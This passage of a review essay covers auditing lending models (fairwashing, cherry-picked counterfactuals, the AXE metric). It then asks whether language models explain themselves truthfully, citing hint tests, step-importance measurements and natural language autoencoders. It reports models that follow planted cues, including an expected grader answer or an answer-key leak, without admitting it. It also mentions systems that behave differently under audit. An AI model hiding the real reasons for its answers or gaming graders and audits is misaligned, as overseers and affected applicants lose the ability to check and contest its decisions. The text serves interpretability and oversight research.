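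The choice of model also affects which counterfactuals are available. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none. A regulator would find it hard to argue that a lender should have chosen a different model when both predict equally well.

None of these choices requires a false statement. If the lender uses model A, it can truthfully tell northern applicants that the branch lowered their scores. An applicant who suspects discrimination by district would struggle to contest that explanation, because model A doesn't use the district as an input. Yet it gave every past applicant the same score that model B would have given.

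Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This seems too strong when someone asks a specific question. For example, there is a definite answer to whether changing only the branch on a loan application would change the score. But if the lender chooses the question, it can pick one with a convenient answer.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP could give innocuous explanations for a classifier that based its decisions on race.

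Fairwashing can also use a simple model that imitates the black box. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) explain that many imitations may match the black box about equally well but differ in how fair they look. An auditor can check how well the imitation matches the black box for each group separately. For example, an imitation might match 95% of decisions overall, but 99% for the majority and only 79% for a minority that makes up a fifth of applicants. Such a gap is suspicious but doesn't prove fairwashing, since any imperfect imitation may match some groups better than others.

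Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model is fair. This is convincing when the lender itself supplies the explanations. But an explanation that ranks race as the most important factor can still count as evidence against the lender, which has no motive to invent it. An auditor should investigate such an explanation, but shouldn't be reassured by a harmless one.

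### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues describe a fictional lender, Bob, who refuses a loan to Alice. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation.

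They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available under the rule the provider is supposed to follow. But an auditor may know only the rule the provider states, not the real one. In another of their examples, a woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual makes her a man who earns €28,000, which takes two changes. Another gives her a permanent job, an income of €26,000 and one more year of age, which takes three. The first is better if the rule is to change the fewest facts, but the second is slightly better on a standard measure of distance. Both rules are reasonable, so a provider who looks at the candidates before announcing a rule can defend either choice.

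How much an auditor can detect depends on what the provider shares:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The model, code, random seeds and stated rule | Whether the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not whether the provider tried others first |
| Only some of these | Whether parts of the account are consistent |
| Only the explanations | Almost nothing in practice |

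Hinns and colleagues tested the first situation on census data, with a provider who avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to pick the closest counterfactual, rerunning the procedure for ten people showed that the claim was false. Rerunning it for the same ten people did not detect a false claim to change as few features as possible, but a check of 100 people found eight for whom a better explanation existed.

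They then imagined that the auditor didn't know the random seeds, which affect both model training and the search for counterfactuals. They compared 100 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same seeds, but one avoided changing the sensitive features and the other could change anything. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided the sensitive features produced explanations with fewer changes on average. An auditor who treated poor-quality explanations as a sign of cherry-picking would therefore often miss it.

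Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the explanations cannot detect manipulation if there are no limits on the possible models and methods. Limits on the model can help. For example, if a lender claims to use a linear model but its explanations imply a pattern that no linear model could produce, the auditor knows that something is wrong.

Because detection is so difficult, they recommend fixing the procedure in advance. A regulator could set the method, ranking rule, random seeds and search time limit for all lenders. This would stop a provider from choosing among explanations after seeing them, but a lender could still choose between models A and B before the procedure starts.

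### Checking explanations against real cases

Another defence is to test whether the features in an explanation predict what the model does. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal et al., 2025) introduces a measure for this called AXE.

Suppose an explanation ranks debt as the most important feature for an applicant the model refused. AXE finds, say, the five other applicants with debts closest to hers, ignoring their other features. If the model refused most of them, AXE correctly predicts that it refused her too. If the explanation had instead ranked her years at her current address first, the model's decisions on the five nearest applicants would probably have been more mixed, and the prediction less reliable. AXE repeats this for every applicant, using the features ranked most important in each one's explanation, and its score is the share of correct predictions.

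Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. The models based their decisions on race or gender, and the researchers wrote both correct explanations and false ones that named a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanations higher for all ten models. For one credit model, the correct explanations scored 0.99 and the false ones 0.69. Two older measures, which change a feature's value and record how much the output changes, were wrong in half of their 20 comparisons.

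This is a good result on a fairly easy test, since each model relied on a single feature and each explanation named only one. Real models combine many features. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the example with two branches, the branch and the district predict the scores equally well, so AXE would rate both explanations equally whichever model the lender used. If a model uses race, and postcode is closely correlated with race, an explanation that names postcode could score almost as well as the correct one.

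### Testing the decisions directly

To run most of these checks, an examiner needs to be able to submit cases to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions instead. The examiner could compare approval rates across groups of people whom the lender did not select. An examiner who also had the source code and training data could confirm that the lender had used a standard explanation method properly, but couldn't show that one reasonable method or setting was the correct one.

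Dismissing explanations altogether seems to go too far, because they can suggest what to test, as the heatmaps did in the horse study. An examiner can get such leads by generating explanations themselves. Bordt and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that the examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs the tests.

In the example with two branches, the examiner can tell the models apart by making two edits to a northern applicant's form. The examiner changes only the branch, then restores it and changes only the district. Model A's score rises to 0.90 after the first edit, and model B's after the second. Neither edited form resembles any past application, so statistics on real applicants could not have distinguished the models.

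Direct tests have limits too. Bordt and colleagues say researchers still need to work out which legal requirements an examiner can check this way. Popoola and Sheppard describe two applicants who differ only in their protected group. The lender approves both, but its model counts debt more heavily against one. An examiner who compared only these two decisions would miss the unequal treatment. The examiner would have to try larger debts until the heavier penalty turned an approval into a refusal.

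Companies can also manipulate audits of outcomes. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that fairness statistics depend on the sample, so a company that supplies the sample can influence the result. It cites work on systems that behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use. Examiners therefore need to choose their own cases and compare the system's answers with records of the lender's real decisions.

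## Do language models explain themselves truthfully?

If the lender replaced its scoring model with a language model, the loan officer could ask why it refused an application and get a fluent answer. LIME and SHAP work out an explanation from a model's outputs, but here the same network that produced the refusal also writes the explanation, word by word, and nothing ensures that it describes what led to the refusal.

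Training doesn't ensure that a language model's explanations match the calculations behind its answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next word of human writing, then reward responses that people or automated graders rate highly, or answers that are correct. The graders can't see the calculation inside the network, so a plausible explanation can earn the same reward whether or not it is faithful.

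Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Unlike a reason given after the refusal, it can affect the answer, because the model processes the words it has already written as it produces each new one. But the network can also carry information forward without writing it down, so the text may omit something that mattered or include steps that didn't.

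### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a language model's answer, but they can add a reason and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model approves an application, but refuses it when researchers resubmit the same form with an extra line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model explains that a debt of £12,000 is too high. The debt was the same both times, so it can't account for the change. The added line does, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

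In 2023 Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to models' prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a cue had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When further training made a model exploit the cues more often, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

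Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam-style multiple-choice questions without a cue, then again with each of six cues that pointed to the same wrong answer. A case counted as influenced only if the model changed its answer to the one the cue suggested. The faithfulness rate is

(influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all influenced answers)

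Young used two methods to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. In one, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning and decided whether it openly depended on the cue. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to three other AI judges. The table covers five cues and 10,276 influenced answers:

| What the cue told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
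|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. The professor ranked first by phrase search but second from last by the Sonnet judge, probably because the search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Someone reading the reasoning would nearly always learn about the professor, but often not how much the opinion had mattered.

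As scored by the Sonnet judge, models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 experiment. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have changed since then.

A model may sometimes leave a cue out of its explanation because the cue didn't influence its answer. When a model is uncertain about a hard question, any small change to the prompt can change its answer, sometimes to the suggested one by chance. Young's sixth cue only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and about 3% of answers switched to it. The cue about an earlier conversation switched about 11%. If roughly 3% of answers switch by chance, more than a quarter of the answers counted as influenced by the earlier-conversation cue were chance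 switches, with no influence to acknowledge.

### Thinking text and visible answers

A loan officer may see only the final answer, not the thinking text before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words connected with the cue in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. Such words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

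The 55.4% probably overstates how much the answers conceal. Thinking text often runs to thousands of words, and the keywords included common ones such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear for other reasons. Many visible answers were also just a letter, which is a natural reply to a multiple-choice question and doesn't misstate the model's reasons, since it gives none.

An explanation is worse when it gives a reason that doesn't appear in the model's thinking text. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text gave medical support for option B, but the model followed the cue and chose D. Its visible answer then defended D with an argument about diluted urine that was nowhere in the thinking text. Young found this case while reading about 60 examples and doesn't estimate how common the pattern is.

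### Do the steps that look important matter?

A hint test looks for one missing reason. It doesn't show whether the steps that do appear in the text had any effect on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting models partway through their reasoning. They cut the text off just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

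A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the step. V is the chance of reaching the original answer without committing to the step, and Q is the same chance once the step is added.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two remarks look equally important, only the second had an effect. It raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

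Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in maths solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, were consequential. They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text alone. The best model did better than random guessing but fell far short of what was possible given the noise in the measurements.

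Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained judges rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct solutions. Even the success with wrong solutions may be partly superficial, since the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer.

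All the judges were language models, so people might do better or worse. The other 98% of steps may still have been necessary. If a model calculates 17 × 6 = 102 on every attempt, restarting it just before that line changes nothing, even though the solution needs the line. But someone reading a correct solution would have trouble telling which steps decided the model's success.

Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test. They gave the model 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and sometimes added a cue suggesting the opposite. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The cue had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began, and in those cases even a step that mentioned the cue changed nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness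 and Monitorability* (2026) found almost no correlation between mentions of a cue and the cue's measured effect inside a model, but it had only about 30 usable cases, too few to be conclusive.

### Putting activations into words

If a model's own account can omit what mattered, researchers might learn more by reading its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes language models trained to translate activations into English.

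A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

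FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the two errors are 0.3 and 1.0, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

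One of their experiments resembles a hint test. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, while the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often. But the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

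NLAs have also provided useful leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across several words and confirming them by other methods.

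A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out false descriptions. The main experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared two NLAs trained for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. They reached almost the same score, 0.70 and 0.68, although over 99% of the second one's claims were false or nonsensical. Training on reconstruction even reduced the first one's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason for the high scores is that the descriptions usually end by correctly quoting the last word of the text. An NLA trained to write only that ending scored 0.67.

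Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. For example, a description might read "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first half, which identifies the activation, so the second half, which explains it, could be false without lowering the score. Similarly, a witness's description may be good enough for the police to find a suspect without establishing what the suspect did.

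*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier NLA-like system whose results fit this argument. The system's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple classifiers were better at reading information from the same activations.

The word "reward" may not have described the activation correctly, even though changing it to "penalty" changed the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but the same edit could have had the same effect whether the activation was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards even numbers.

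They are right that the reconstruction score can't show that an explanation is correct. This matters less when researchers use an NLA only to get ideas, as with the Russian replies, because they can check the ideas against the training data. It matters most for questions such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, where there is no record to check. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately. An explanatory claim would count as a hypothesis until someone had altered the activation and found that the model behaved as the claim predicts.

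### When reasoning text is more informative

Hint tests may make chain of thought look less faithful than it is, because a model can follow a cue without any reasoning. In a long problem, however, the model has to write some intermediate results into the text, because a network can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word. Du and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Consistent with this, they found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easier school-level problems did so less often. A refusal based on a few facts about income and debt is probably more like the easier problems.

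An explanation can also omit something without being deceptive. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many explanations that fail the hint test are merely incomplete, as any short explanation must be. To test this, the study generated many explanations for each question and calculated how often at least one in a set of 16 would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the rate was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, but below 50% for the other two models. For two other kinds of cue, extra attempts made little difference.

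The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

This supports the view that the model could mention the cue but often happened not to. But the loan applicant gets one explanation, not 16, and it may omit the reason she needed to challenge.

Another hypothesis, from Young, is that the omission may be a side effect of training rather than an attempt to hide anything. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for repeating in its answer a cue it mentioned in its thinking text. If so, different training might make the omission less common.

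### Training for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training models on how their responses fit together instead of judging each response alone. Suppose the language model tells the applicant that it would have approved her with a debt of £8,000. The developers can submit the same form with that debt and see whether it does. A consistency function φ is 0 if the two responses agree and −1 if they conflict, and training tries to maximise

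(ordinary training objective) + λ × (average of φ)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The first term is necessary because a model could otherwise be consistent in useless ways, for example by refusing everyone and always predicting a refusal.

When a model's statement about itself conflicts with its behaviour, training can change either one. Suppose the model states that an applicant's sex makes no difference to its decision, but changing the sex on the form changes the decision. Training could teach the model to report this influence or to stop using sex. Pres, Li and colleagues list faithful chain of thought as a possible use of such training. In a hint test, for example, developers could penalise reasoning that omits a cue whenever removing the cue changes the answer.

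Their paper argues for this approach but does not test it, and it cites an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. The training also checks only the changes that developers think to try. A model could learn to predict its decisions correctly for every debt from £5,000 to £20,000 and still give the wrong reason for refusing someone whose form contains an untested cue.
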